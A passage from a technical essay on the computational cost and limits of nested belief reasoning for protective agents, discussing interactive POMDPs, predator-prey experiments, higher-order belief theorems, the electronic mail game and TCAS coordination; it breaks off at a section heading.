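Even one POMDP can be too hard to solve exactly. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which describes a planning aid for language models, restates the standard results. Over a finite number of moves, the problem is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method for such problems stays fast as they get larger. Over an infinite number of moves, the problem is *undecidable*, so no program can solve every case correctly, however long it runs. Both results already apply at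 level 0, and further levels multiply the number of hard problems without making each one harder in kind.

Undecidability is the less serious of the two in practice. If an agent values a reward 10% less for each move it has to wait, and no reward or penalty exceeds 100, a plan for the next 66 moves comes within 1 point of the best possible total. But 66 moves is far too many to plan exactly. In the two-agent tiger game, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz count 18 beliefs an agent could hold after one move, 324 after two and more than 100,000 after four. Planning further ahead therefore leaves less computing time for deeper modeling.

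### Four predators and a prey

Vidal and Durfee (1995), in *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, measured how much computation extra levels of modeling took and how much they helped in a simulated chase. Four predators try to surround a prey that moves at random on a square grid. All five move at the same time, and no two can share a square.

Each predator builds a table that scores every combination of moves. A combination scores higher if it brings that predator closer to the prey or leaves the predators on more sides of the prey. Each of the four predators has five options and the prey has four, so the table has 5⁴ × 4 = 2,500 entries. To predict another predator, a predator also builds that predator's table, and it repeats this at each further level. At the deepest level, it assumes that every action is equally likely.

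A predator models three others and considers one model of each, so every level has three times as many tables as the level above it. The whole tree contains 1 table if it stops at depth 0, 4 if it stops at depth 1, 13 at depth 2 and 40 at depth 3.

| Method | Tables per move | Average steps to surround the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 1 | Never succeeded |
| Depth 1 | 4 | 23.4 |
| Depth 2 | 13 | 22.4 |
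| Depth 3 | 40 | 17.3 |
| Selective method | 4.2 on average | 18.5 |
| Greedy rule (just get closer to the prey) | None | 42.0 |

Vidal and Durfee say the predators failed at depth 0 because they could not predict one another. But the greedy predators could not predict one another either, and they still caught the prey, so assuming that everyone else moves at random seems to have been worse than assuming nothing about them.

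Going from depth 1 to depth 2 more than tripled the number of tables and saved one step. That difference could be chance, since each figure averages as few as 20 runs and comes without a margin of error. The five steps saved at depth 3 are more convincing. All four predators reasoned to the same depth, so each one underestimated the others, but the deeper groups still did better. Perhaps a predator's best move depended mostly on everyone's position, so forecasts at neighbouring depths often agreed.

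Whether the extra depth is worthwhile depends on how long a table takes to build. If *x* is that time as a fraction of the time needed to make a move, the whole chase takes about

steps × (tables per move × *x* + 1)

Applying this formula to the results gives the following times, measured in moves.

| Time to build one table | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
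| Negligible | 23.4 | 22.4 | 17.3 | 18.5 |
| 1% of a move | 24.3 | 25.3 | 24.2 | 19.3 |
| 3% of a move | 26.2 | 31.1 | 38.1 | 20.8 |
| 10% of a move | 32.8 | 51.5 | 86.5 | 26.3 |

Depth 3 loses its advantage over depth 1 when computing a table takes about 1% of the time needed for a move. At about 3.6%, the depth-3 predators are slower than the greedy ones. The formula still overstates the benefit of deeper reasoning, because it assumes the prey stands still while the predators compute.

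### Working out only the models that matter

The selective method nearly matched depth 3 with about a tenth of the tables. It works as follows:

1. The agent builds its own table, assumes that the others choose at random, and picks its best action.
2. For each model that it has not yet worked out, it looks up a rough guess of what that agent would do.
3. It checks whether its own best action would change if the guess were right.
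4. It estimates how much it would gain from the change and subtracts the cost of the time needed to work out the model.
5. It works out the model with the largest estimated gain, updates its best action and returns to step 2. If no model offers a positive gain, it acts.

The estimated gain is the payoff of the new action, minus the payoff of the old action, minus a time penalty. The agent calculates both payoffs using the new forecast. If a forecast would not change the action, the payoffs cancel and only the penalty remains, so the agent skips that model.

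The two guards show why both payoffs must use the new forecast. Suppose a guard expects its partner to correct 8, so it plans to correct 1.6 and expects a total loss from error and effort of 0.8. Modeling its partner one level deeper would predict a correction of only 1.6, and the guard's best reply would then be to correct 6.72, for a loss of 14.1. If the partner really is going to correct 1.6, the guard's original plan would give a loss of 46.9, so changing it gains 32.8, before accounting for the time the deeper forecast takes. Comparing 14.1 with 0.8 instead would wrongly make the deeper forecast look like a bad idea, since skipping it would not make the partner correct more.

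This method can show whether a deeper model would change an agent's decision, but it assumes that the deeper forecast is correct. In this example, if the partner is really at depth 0 and corrects 8, switching to 6.72 raises the guard's loss from 0.8 to 33.6, an increase of 32.8.

### Where the rough guesses come from

Vidal and Durfee prepared the guesses in advance. They generated random positions, ran the full method to three or four levels on each, and stored the resulting actions in a lookup table. There are about 410 billion possible positions, so they grouped similar ones. For example, they recorded which side of the prey each predator was on but treated all distances above two squares as the same. This left about 3,000 groups, usually with around five stored results each.

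The count of 4.2 tables leaves out the preparation, which takes 13 to 40 tables for each of roughly 15,000 stored results, or 195,000 to 600,000 tables in total. Compared with depth 3, the selective method saves each predator about 614 tables per chase. Four predators sharing the lookup table would need between 80 and 250 chases to save as many tables as the preparation used.

The guesses can mislead when a group contains two positions that look alike but call for different actions. They can also mislead because the lookup table records where everyone is but not what they believe. Positions were enough for these predators, who all saw the same grid and wanted the same thing, but they would not be enough for the Tupolev's crew, who were looking for the Boeing on the wrong side.

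The method also considers one model at a time, so it can stop too early. Learning about either of two colleagues alone might not change an agent's decision, even if learning about both would, and the agent would then find no gain in either. Vidal and Durfee suggest allowing slightly negative gains to reduce this problem, but they did not do so in their tests.

*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) proposes a similar stopping rule. An agent moves from depth *k* − 1 to depth *k* only if it expects its confidence to rise by more than a threshold that reflects the mental effort. For a protective agent, Vidal and Durfee's measure seems better, because greater confidence has no practical value if it doesn't change what the agent does.

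### Sampling possible beliefs

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's *interactive particle filter* replaces the full set of interactive states with a random sample of N "particles", each pairing a state of the world with a belief the other agent might hold. After each move, it updates every particle, then draws a new sample of N from them, weighted towards those that fit the new observation.

At level 2, each particle contains the other agent's belief, which is itself a set of N particles, so the sample sizes multiply. The table shows how long one belief update took in the two-agent tiger game. The regular grid, a simpler method, spaces its points evenly over all the possibilities.

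| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Particle filter, 500 particles | 0.15 seconds | 2 minutes 23 seconds |
| Particle filter, 1,000 particles | 0.33 seconds | 11 minutes 41 seconds |
| Regular grid, 1,000 points | 1 minute 25 seconds | 77 minutes |

These times come from a Pentium 4 computer, and modern hardware would be much faster, so the ratio between the levels matters more. With 1,000 particles, the second level took about 2,100 times as long as the first. The filter was more than 250 times as fast as the grid at level 1, but less than 7 times as fast at level 2.

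The sampling reduced performance only slightly, at least at level 1. When the agent planned three moves ahead, the worst result was 2.8 points below the best possible average with 1,000 particles and 4.4 points below with 100. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. It allows a loss of up to 78 points with 1,000 particles and covers only level 1. At deeper levels, a small error in a belief could change the action the agent predicts, and Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz could not find a useful limit on the resulting loss.

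They also sampled the agent's possible future observations instead of planning for all of them. This cut the time for a four-move plan from 19 minutes to 3 and let them plan seven moves ahead in 12 minutes. Without sampling, the program ran out of memory at five moves.

Another suggestion is to use fewer particles at deeper levels, on the theory that deeply nested beliefs are less likely to affect the decision. If each level had half as many particles as the one above, the total would stay below twice the number at the top level. That holds only if all the particles at one level share a single set at the next. If each of 1,000 particles kept its own set of 500, the second level alone would have 500,000.

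### Grouping models that predict the same behaviour

Many different beliefs lead to the same action. With one move left in the tiger game, an agent will listen whether it is 40% or 60% sure that the tiger is on the left, so a forecaster has no reason to distinguish the two beliefs.

Candidate models of the other agent multiply on every move, because each combination of action and observation can lead it to a different belief. With three actions and six possible observations, one model can become as many as 18. In *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi, Zeng and Chen limit the number of models by grouping those with similar beliefs and keeping a fixed number of representatives, chosen from near the centre of each group.

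In the tiger game, the grouped version started with 100 models and kept 50. The time to compute a four-move plan fell from 83.6 seconds to 10.5. The exact method ran out of memory at five moves, while the grouped version reached eight. In a second game, about maintaining a machine, the four-move time fell from 99.2 seconds to 18.7. Average rewards approached those of the exact method as the grouped version kept more models.

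This method's guarantee limits how much the *other* agent would lose by following the plan of a nearby representative. A protector needs a limit on its own loss, and Doshi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not limit the forecasting agent's loss. The other agent may lose very little even when the two plans look completely different. For example, a driver may find swerving left and swerving right almost equally good, but the driver of an oncoming car needs to know which way the first will swerve.

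In a game about contributing to a common fund, they also cut the time needed to compute an exact solution from 12.2 seconds to 0.5 by describing the public and private money separately instead of listing every combination.

Sampling and grouping reduce the number of branches at each node, but the tree still grows exponentially. With 50 representatives of one other agent, there are up to 2,500 models to solve at level 2 and 125,000 at level 3.

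### Assuming that everyone sees the same thing

Hoang and Low's nested MDP avoids exponential growth. Because no agent has private beliefs to track, each agent's planning problem needs to be solved only once per level, and every higher level can reuse the solution. For two agents, reasoning at depth *k* requires solving about 2*k* planning problems, or 20 at depth 10. Total time is proportional to *kh*|S|², where *h* is the number of moves planned and |S| is the number of states.

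In a game with ten states, I-POMDP Lite, which uses these forecasts, took 0.02 seconds to plan one move ahead and 24 seconds to plan ten moves ahead. A full I-POMDP took 177 seconds to plan only two moves ahead. In a game with 100 states, I-POMDP Lite planned 100 moves ahead in about six and a half hours, while the full version could not plan two moves ahead within twelve hours.

Although I-POMDP Lite also did better than the full version in play, its forecasts cannot represent an agent who is mistaken about the world. This is a serious limitation for a protective agent because people often need protection when they have not noticed a danger. Its nested MDP cannot represent, for example, a driver who pulls out because a lorry is hiding the oncoming car.

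### Training a network in advance

Neural networks can take over part of the reasoning without this assumption. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, tested this in a simulation where Alice wants to put two particular blocks together and an observer has to work out whether Bob wants to help or hinder her. Bob doesn't know Alice's goal at first, so the observer must consider what Bob thinks she is trying to do, which is depth 2. Ten blocks make 45 possible pairs, so with Bob's two possible motives there are 90 hypotheses.

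An exact calculation checks all 90 hypotheses. Jha and colleagues trained a network on simulated games to suggest likely goals for Alice, and their program then checked only those suggestions by planning. With 6 hypotheses instead of 90, the program was about as accurate as the exact calculation. The network on its own identified Alice's goal only about 17% of the time, but that was good enough because the planning step gave little weight to its bad suggestions.

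The second test simulated cars at an intersection, where drivers could honk at someone who had not seen them. To predict a honk, the program had to infer what one driver believed another had failed to notice. It matched the exact calculation with 9 hypotheses instead of 72. A network trained to predict the drivers' actions without planning never correctly predicted a honk. The combined method also did better than that network when there was an extra car or an inattentive driver.

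Jha and colleagues report how many hypotheses the program had to check, but not how long it took. They tested nothing deeper than level 2. The program also needs training before it can check fewer hypotheses, and they generated the training examples with the slow, exact method.

The NestRL agents of Biswas and colleagues do even less explicit reasoning during play. A network compresses the game's history into a short list of numbers, which replaces a nested belief. Each extra level requires one more round of training. Once trained, a level-2 agent should need about as much time per move as a level-1 agent with a network of the same size.

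### Methods from 2025 and 2026

A language model can also answer directly instead of searching. *OSCToM* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on difficult questions about nested beliefs. It answers in 2.62 seconds on average, compared with 15.0 seconds for a system that calls a language model repeatedly while searching. Prompting a model to simulate each opponent in a separate session, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4, also adds calls at each level. Answering directly avoids those calls, but a model's speed doesn't show whether its answers stay correct at greater depths. Even 2.62 seconds is more than half of the five seconds that TCAS allows a pilot.

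*The Observer-Situation Lattice* (2026) instead stores everyone's beliefs in one shared structure, so a program doesn't need a separate copy of the world for every nested belief. The full system took 7.6 milliseconds in a timing test and passed a test of second-level beliefs that used classic psychology puzzles, such as whether Sally knows that Anne has moved her toy. A protective agent must also predict how others will act on their beliefs, and that planning takes most of the computation in an interactive POMDP.

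Other recent work focuses on large groups. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares how long several methods take with 5 to 40 agents. If every agent tracks every other agent's beliefs, 40 agents need 1,560 sets of beliefs. In one alternative, each agent tracks only its nearest neighbours, and the number it tracks grows with the logarithm of the group's size. This suits agents affected mainly by those around them, but leaving out a distant colleague that controls the same equipment would be dangerous.

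*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also uses statistical techniques and approximate solutions to keep nested reasoning manageable. This recent work reduces the computation by approximating the answer, preparing it in advance or leaving something out, but none of it removes the basic difficulty.

### When a late answer is worse than a shallow one

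Vidal and Durfee allow for deadlines by adding an urgency term to the cost of time. The term rises toward infinity as the deadline approaches, so the agent stops modeling and acts, no matter how much more it might learn.

A protective agent often does not know exactly when its chance to intervene will end. Suppose a depth-1 agent takes half a second to choose an intervention that works 70% of the time, while a depth-2 agent takes two seconds to choose one that works 90% of the time. If the opportunity could end at any moment and lasts five seconds on average, the depth-1 agent succeeds 63% of the time and the depth-2 agent 60%. If it lasts 20 seconds on average, they succeed 68% and 81% of the time, respectively. The depth-2 agent does better only when the opportunity lasts more than about six seconds on average.

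The difference in thinking time can be much larger than this. Judging from the times for the tiger game, an agent that had to finish a level-2 update in the 0.33 seconds the particle filter needed at level 1 could use only about 20 to 35 particles instead of 1,000, so its forecast would be deeper but much rougher. In Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's drone example, planning four moves ahead took two hours even at level 1, and the person the drone was looking for could have moved far away in that time.

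A late intervention can also do harm. While one guard is working out what its colleague will do, the colleague may correct the error, and the first guard's correction then overshoots. Subtracting a penalty for time does not account for this, because the delay has changed which action is right. An agent that has spent a while thinking should check the situation again before it acts.

As a precaution, an agent can have an action ready from the start and replace it only if further modeling finds a better one, as the selective method does. However, deeper reasoning does not always improve the answer steadily. On the narrow road, each extra level reverses the driver's decision, so a driver who reasons until time runs out will swerve or drive on depending on when that happens. It is safer to choose a depth beforehand, based on who else is likely to be on the road, and to use any remaining time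 to check what the other driver has seen.

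## When do deeper levels stop mattering, and when is no finite depth enough?

The two guards correct 8, 1.6, 6.72 and 2.62 at depths 0 to 3. Each extra level changes the correction by less than the one before, first by 6.4, then 5.12, then 4.1, so eventually another level makes no practical difference. A driver on the narrow road never reaches that point, because every extra level switches the driver's choice between swerving and driving on.

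The difference comes from the *response slope*, which is how much an agent's best action changes when its prediction of the others' actions changes by one unit. The guard corrects 0.8 units less for every extra unit it expects from its partner, so its slope has size 0.8. If the size is below 1, a prediction error shrinks with each step from one agent's reasoning to the other's. The driver has only two actions, so a small change in its prediction can flip its decision.

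### How much deeper beliefs can change

Weinstein and Yildiz (2006) turned this idea into a theorem in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*. They count *orders* of belief. A first-order belief is about a fact, such as the size of an error. A second-order belief is about the other agent's first-order belief, and so on.

Their first example is a market with two firms that sell the same product. The price is θ − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the firms' outputs and θ is the strength of demand, which neither firm knows for sure. Production costs nothing, so firm 1 earns q₁(θ − q₁ − q₂), and its best output is

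q₁ = ½·E₁[θ] − ½·E₁[q₂]

where E₁ stands for firm 1's expectation. Firm 2 follows the same rule with the numbers exchanged. Putting firm 2's rule into firm 1's gives

q₁ = ½·E₁[θ] − ¼·E₁E₂[θ] + ¼·E₁E₂[q₁]

The middle term contains E₁E₂[θ], which is what firm 1 expects firm 2 to expect demand to be. The last term contains firm 1's own output, so the same substitution works again, and repeating it gives

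q₁ = ½·E₁[θ] − ¼·E₁E₂[θ] + ⅛·E₁E₂E₁[θ] − …

Each order of belief counts half as much as the one before. Weinstein and Yildiz keep outputs between 0 and 1, so all the orders after the first *k* together can change the answer by at most 1/2^*k*. This limit is 0.125 after three orders and less than 0.001 after ten.

The general theorem replaces one-half with *b*, an upper limit on the size of every agent's response slope. Let D be the largest difference between two actions an agent could take in equilibrium. If *b* is below 1, an agent's beliefs above order *k* can change its equilibrium action by at most *b*^*k* · D.

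The proof works one order at a time. Suppose only an agent's beliefs at order 5 and above change. From the agent's point of view, the others' beliefs have then changed only at order 4 and above. If that moves their actions by at most one unit, the agent's best action moves by at most *b*. The same step applies to the others' actions, so each order contributes another factor of *b*.

To predict an action to within a margin ε, it is therefore enough to know the first *k* orders of belief, where

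*k* ≥ log(D/ε) / log(1/*b*)

The table applies this formula to actions that could differ by up to 10 units.

| Limit on the slope, *b* | Orders needed for a margin of 0.1 | Orders needed for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 31 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 688 |

Greater precision requires only a few more levels, but a slope close to 1 requires a great many. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that the required order may be too high to be useful in practice.

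### How deep the two guards would have to go

With c = 1, a guard's best response is (E − a_j)/2, which is the firm's rule with the error in place of demand. A guard that sees an error of 10 but thinks its partner has noticed nothing expects no help and corrects 5, as at depth 0. If the guard thinks its partner has seen the error but believes it is the only one who has, the guard expects the partner to correct 5 and corrects 2.5 itself, as at depth 1. A false belief about what others have noticed therefore has the same effect here as a limit on reasoning, and both matter less at each further level.

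Each additional level multiplies the distance between a guard's correction and the equilibrium by 1/(1 + c). At c = 0.25, a depth-0 guard's correction is 8 and the equilibrium is 4.44, so the distance at depth *k* is 3.56 × 0.8^*k*.

| Cost of effort, c | Size of the slope | Correction at depth 0 | Equilibrium correction | Depth needed to come within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
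| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.44 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.52 | 4.88 | 79 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Any two corrections that add up to 10 | Never |

At c = 0 the levels alternate between 10 and 0 forever. Two guards at the same even depth correct 20 between them, and two at the same odd depth correct nothing. This problem arises when acting takes little effort, because each guard then fills nearly the whole gap it expects its partner to leave. Many software agents are in this position, since an extra intervention takes them almost no effort.

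More guards also make the slope steeper. If each of the other *n* − 1 guards corrects one unit more, a guard's best response falls by (n − 1)/(1 + c), which is 1.6 for three guards at c = 0.25. A depth-1 guard expects the other two to correct 8 each, for a total of 16. That is 6 more than needed, so it pushes 4.8 in the opposite direction. A depth-2 guard corrects 15.7, and a depth-3 guard pushes 17.1 the wrong way. If the guards cannot push backwards, their corrections alternate between 8 and 0 as depth increases.

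The three guards still have an equilibrium, at 3.08 each, but each deeper level of reasoning takes them further from it. The levels converge only if c is greater than *n* − 2, which means that a guard acting alone would correct less than 1/(*n* − 1) of the error, or less than a ninth in a team of ten.

Once the slopes are too steep, knowing many orders of belief may tell an observer almost nothing. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, studied the same kind of market with many firms. Suppose all the firms know the exact payoffs, know that they all know them, and so on up to the thousandth order, and any remaining doubt about the payoffs is tiny. With enough firms, an observer still could not rule out any output for a firm between zero and what a monopolist would produce.

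### Why equilibrium may be the wrong target

A protective agent should aim to be close to equilibrium only if the other agents are close to it too. At c = 0.25, a guard at depth 17 corrects 4.36. With a depth-0 partner, which corrects 8, the total is 12.36, an overshoot of 2.36. With the same partner, a guard at depth 1 would have left an error of only 0.4 and done far less computing. Most of the people in Nagel's guessing game were nearer to depth 0 or 1 than to equilibrium, so a protective agent working with people should often expect partners far from equilibrium.

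The equilibrium correction has some value as a compromise when the partner's depth is unknown. With partners at depths 0 to 3, a guard that corrects 4.44 leaves an error of at most 4, while guards at depths 0, 1, 2 and 3 leave errors of up to 6, 6.8, 4.72 and 5.78, respectively. A designer who knows E and c can calculate the equilibrium directly, so the guard doesn't have to work through 17 levels.

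### The email game

When a task requires two agents to act together, a single doubt many levels up can stop them both. Rubinstein (1989) described the best-known example in *The Electronic Mail Game*. The version here uses the payoffs from Strzalecki (2014), *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, but replaces the two generals with two mountain rescue crews.

Half the time, a climber needs help, and only the first crew knows whether one does. If a climber needs help, the first crew's computer automatically emails the second crew's computer, which sends back a confirmation. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until the network loses a message, as it does with 1% of them. Each crew sees how many messages its own computer has sent, then decides whether to go.

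A rescue takes both crews. If both go and a climber needs help, each crew scores 1. A crew that goes alone, or goes when nobody needs help, scores −2. A crew that stays scores 0. Going is therefore worthwhile only if a crew thinks the chance of a successful rescue is at least two-thirds.

If nobody needs help, the first crew stays. The second crew then sees no message, so it is 99% sure that nobody needs help and stays as well.

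Now suppose the first crew has sent one message and received no reply. Either its message was lost (a 1% chance), or the message arrived and the reply was lost (a 0.99 × 1% chance). The first explanation is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and in that case the second crew has seen nothing and will stay. Even if the second crew would certainly go in the other case, going is worth only 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2 = −0.51 to the first crew, so it stays.

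When the second crew has received one message and no reply to its confirmation, there is also a 50.3% chance that its confirmation was lost. If it was lost, the first crew is in the position just described and stays, so the second crew stays too. The same argument applies to the first crew after one confirmation, the second crew after two messages, and every later position.

| Crew | What it has seen | Most that going could be worth |
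|---|---|---|
| First | Nobody needs help | −2 |
| Second | No message | −1.97 |
| First | No reply to its first message | −0.51 |
| Second | One message, and no reply to its confirmation | −0.51 |
| First | One confirmation, and no reply to its second message | −0.51 |
| Either | Any later position | −0.51 |

When a climber needs help, the computers exchange 100 messages on average, and 99% of the time both crews know about the climber, but neither ever goes. A more reliable network would make the exchange longer, but the crews still wouldn't go, because after the last message one crew is always slightly more likely than not to be a step ahead of the other. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, work through the argument with different payoffs and odds and reach the same result. According to *Faulty Communication*, the failure also occurs with more realistic message timing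 and can occur with more than two players.

Confirmations make things worse in this example. If the first crew sent one message and the second could not reply, the first could go whenever a climber needed help and the second could go whenever it received the message. They would succeed 99% of the time, and the first crew's expected payoff from going would be 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. Neither crew would want to change its plan. With automatic replies, a missing reply gives the first crew a reason to stay, which gives the second crew a reason to doubt that the first will go, and so on.

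The failure also depends on the payoffs. If going alone scored −0.5 instead of −2, going without a reply to a message could score 0.25 on average, and the argument would fail at that step. Agents are most vulnerable to this failure when an unsuccessful attempt loses at least about as much as a successful one gains.

### Shallower reasoners often do coordinate

Most people, including Rubinstein, would find it strange for the crews to stay at home after 50 confirmations. Strzalecki explains this intuition with the level-k model. If a naive level-0 crew always goes, a first crew at level *k* goes once its computer has sent more than *k*/2 messages, and a second crew goes after more than (*k* − 1)/2. At level 4, or depth 3, the first crew's computer must send three messages and the second's must send two. With a 1% loss rate, this happens 96% of the time.

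In the ordinary level-k model, the number of messages needed rises without limit as the crews reason more deeply. It need not rise in the cognitive hierarchy model, where deep reasoners also allow for much shallower ones. With the mix of levels that Camerer and colleagues suggest for new games, every crew would go once one message had arrived in each direction, which happens 98% of the time. Strzalecki shows that some finite number of messages can be enough for everyone even if some players reason without limit, as long as these players make up less than a third of the population and know it.

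All of this depends on what the naive crew does. If it never goes, no deeper crew goes either.

Strzalecki also describes an experiment that Colin Camerer reported in 2003, in which people played a version of the email game with a cap on the number of messages. In the early rounds very few people held back, and nobody did after six or more messages. As they played with new partners, they began to require more messages before acting, and eventually more than the cap allowed. Strzalecki suggests that they either came to expect deeper reasoning from others or reasoned more deeply themselves. Practising with one another could likewise make protective agents worse at acting together.

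### How sure do the agents have to be?

A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The rescue crews never reach common knowledge, however many messages arrive. Monderer and Samet (1989) proposed a weaker condition in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. An event is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on.

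One check can replace this endless list. It is enough to find an event that, whenever it happens, leaves every agent at least *p* sure that it has happened. In the version without confirmations, the event could be "a climber needs help and the message arrived". When it happens, the second crew is certain of it and the first is 99% sure. It is therefore common 0.99-belief, well above the two-thirds that the crews need.

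With automatic confirmations, no number of messages passes the check. For example, when the computers have sent exactly ten messages, one crew cannot tell whether the total is nine or ten, and thinks nine slightly more likely. That crew is therefore less than 50% sure that at least ten messages were sent, even though they were. Morris (1999) uses a similar example in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* to show that giving agents more information can destroy common *p*-belief.

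Morris also shows why a chain of individual beliefs is not enough. Ann could be 99% sure of something, 99% sure that Bob is 99% sure of it, 99% sure that Bob is 99% sure that she is, and so on, with Bob's beliefs following the same pattern. The two might still have no common *p*-belief for any *p* above one-half, because someone can be nearly sure of each statement without being nearly sure that all of them are true. A protective agent that checks only its own chain of nested beliefs could be overconfident that its partner will act.

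### Programs that read each other

The rescue crews fail because they lack information, but complete information about the other agent creates a different problem. In 1987 the game theorist Ken Binmore described players as decision procedures that each receive a full description of the other and choose an action. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains why no such procedure can always choose the best response. In matching pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so the two choices cannot both be best responses.

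Rubinstein, in a book that includes the chapter *Finite Horizon Paradoxes*, shows what would happen if the players were computer programs. The obvious method is to run the other program and respond to its choice. If both programs do this, neither ever finishes, because each is waiting for the other's result.

Rubinstein also describes a program that no opponent can predict correctly. It reads its opponent's code, works out what the opponent will output when given this program as input, and then outputs something else. An opponent that tries to forecast the program's choice will therefore either get it wrong or never finish running and produce no forecast.

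For a protective agent, the obvious danger is an attacker who has a copy of its forecasting software and enough time to run it before acting. The agent can make this attack harder by keeping its code secret or by choosing partly at random. Randomness can limit the damage even when the agent's forecasts are wrong. In matching pennies, a player who picks heads or tails at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent who cannot see the choice before making their own.

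### Learning to predict a rival

Real agents seldom read each other's code. Nachbar shows that much the same conflict arises when they instead start with open minds and try to learn to predict each other from experience. In his example, two people play matching pennies repeatedly. Each gives some probability to each of three strategies the other might use: always playing heads, always playing tails, or tossing a fair coin every time.

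Suppose both play heads in the first round. Now the player who wants to match thinks the other may always play heads, and so keeps playing heads. The player who wants to differ reasons the same way and switches to tails. Neither plan is among the three the other player considered, because each depends on what happened in the first round.

From then on, the first player plays heads and the second plays tails, and the first loses every round. Having seen both heads and tails, the first player has ruled out two of the three possibilities and concludes that the second is tossing a coin. Both choices look equally good, so the first player has no reason to stop playing heads. A coin would produce 20 losses in a row only about once in a million tries, but the player has no other explanation left. The receiver in the bargaining game of *ℵ-IPOMDP* was stuck in the same way.

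Adding more possibilities does not solve the problem. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that three reasonable conditions conflict in a large class of repeated games:

- Each player would learn to predict any plan that it considers possible.
- Each player's best plan is one that the other considers possible.
- The players consider a varied enough range of plans, without arbitrarily leaving out simple variants.

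The proof pairs every plan with an "evil twin", a plan that exploits it. In matching pennies, the twin of a matching player's plan always picks the opposite side. If the player considers the twin possible and would learn to predict it, the player would eventually see that its own plan was losing and change it, so the original plan cannot be the best one. A plan flexible enough to respond to every possibility is more complicated than any of them, and adding it to the possibilities requires a still more complicated plan. The theorem also covers players who settle for nearly the best plan and who choose partly at random.

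Nachbar notes that in one common learning model, each player behaves as if certain of being more sophisticated than the other. Fixed-depth agents make that assumption by design, and the theorem suggests that letting them consider a wider range of opponents would not remove it entirely. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, add that even when a simple program has a simple best response, finding that response can take a more powerful kind of program, an advantage that two agents cannot both have over each other.

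Despite these results, two players can predict each other well if they happen to start with suitable beliefs. Norman, in a reply to Nachbar, also finds that rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. Protectors usually want to be predictable to each other, so they have a better chance of predicting each other than a defender has of predicting an attacker.

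### The belief that no model can include

In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler found a limit that applies before anyone chooses an action. They use "assumption" for a person's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. In their example, Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then what he assumes about her is true, so in her view his assumption is right, which contradicts her belief. If she does not believe it is wrong, then what he assumes about her is false, so in her view his assumption is wrong, again a contradiction. Ann can describe this combination of beliefs but cannot hold it.

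Brandenburger and Keisler prove that every model of two people's beliefs has a gap of this kind if the people can reason in ordinary first-order logic, which includes "not", "and", "every" and "some". At least one of them cannot assume some statement that could be true of the other. Complete models exist for more restricted languages, including one without "not".

A lifeguard will probably never need the belief that Ann cannot hold. The theorem matters more to a designer who hopes to avoid choosing a depth by giving an agent every possible model of the others, because no list of models can be complete. Together with Binmore's and Nachbar's results, it means that no agent can both model its rivals completely and respond optimally to all of them.

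The finite levels of an interactive POMDP avoid the contradiction because an agent considers only agents at lower levels. As a result, it will misjudge its equals, such as another copy of itself. Researchers have proposed ways for agents to reason about equals. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, for example, suggests giving them deliberately partial models of one another.

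## Can an agent protect others without deep recursion?

When two airliners are on course to collide, one TCAS unit chooses a direction and sends a message to the other, which chooses the opposite direction. The message replaces a forecast, so neither unit has to reason about the other's reasoning. Agents can also avoid deep recursion by announcing a policy in advance, by calculating an equilibrium directly or, in theory, by running each other's programs. Each method assumes something about the other agents and can fail when that assumption is wrong.

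### How two TCAS units agree

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how a collision avoidance unit chooses whether its pilot should climb or descend. The unit assumes that the other aircraft will hold its present speed and course, which makes this a depth-0 method. It then calculates how far apart the two aircraft would pass in each case and picks the direction that gives more vertical distance.

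The messages do the rest. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, sets out the procedure:

1. Before choosing a direction, a unit checks whether it has received a message from the other aircraft.
2. If it has not, it chooses the better direction for its own aircraft and sends a restriction, such as "do not pass above".
3. If it has, it chooses the direction that the restriction leaves open.
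4. Each unit repeats its message at least once a second until the danger has passed.

Each unit still decides for itself how fast its pilot should climb or descend.

One unit usually detects the danger slightly before the other, so its choice stands. If both detect it at the same moment, they may choose the same direction. Every aircraft's transponder (the radio that replies to radar) has its own 24-bit address, and the unit with the higher address then reverses its choice. This rule works because the addresses differ, even though they don't indicate which aircraft is better placed to climb. Two identical agents at the same depth have no such difference to break the tie.

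EUROCONTROL says "coordination" is a misleading word for this, because the units transmit their intentions but never negotiate. Often they have little need to do even that, since only one of the two aircraft receives an instruction in 80% of encounters, and both do in 16%.

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews respond.

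### Whom the pilot obeys
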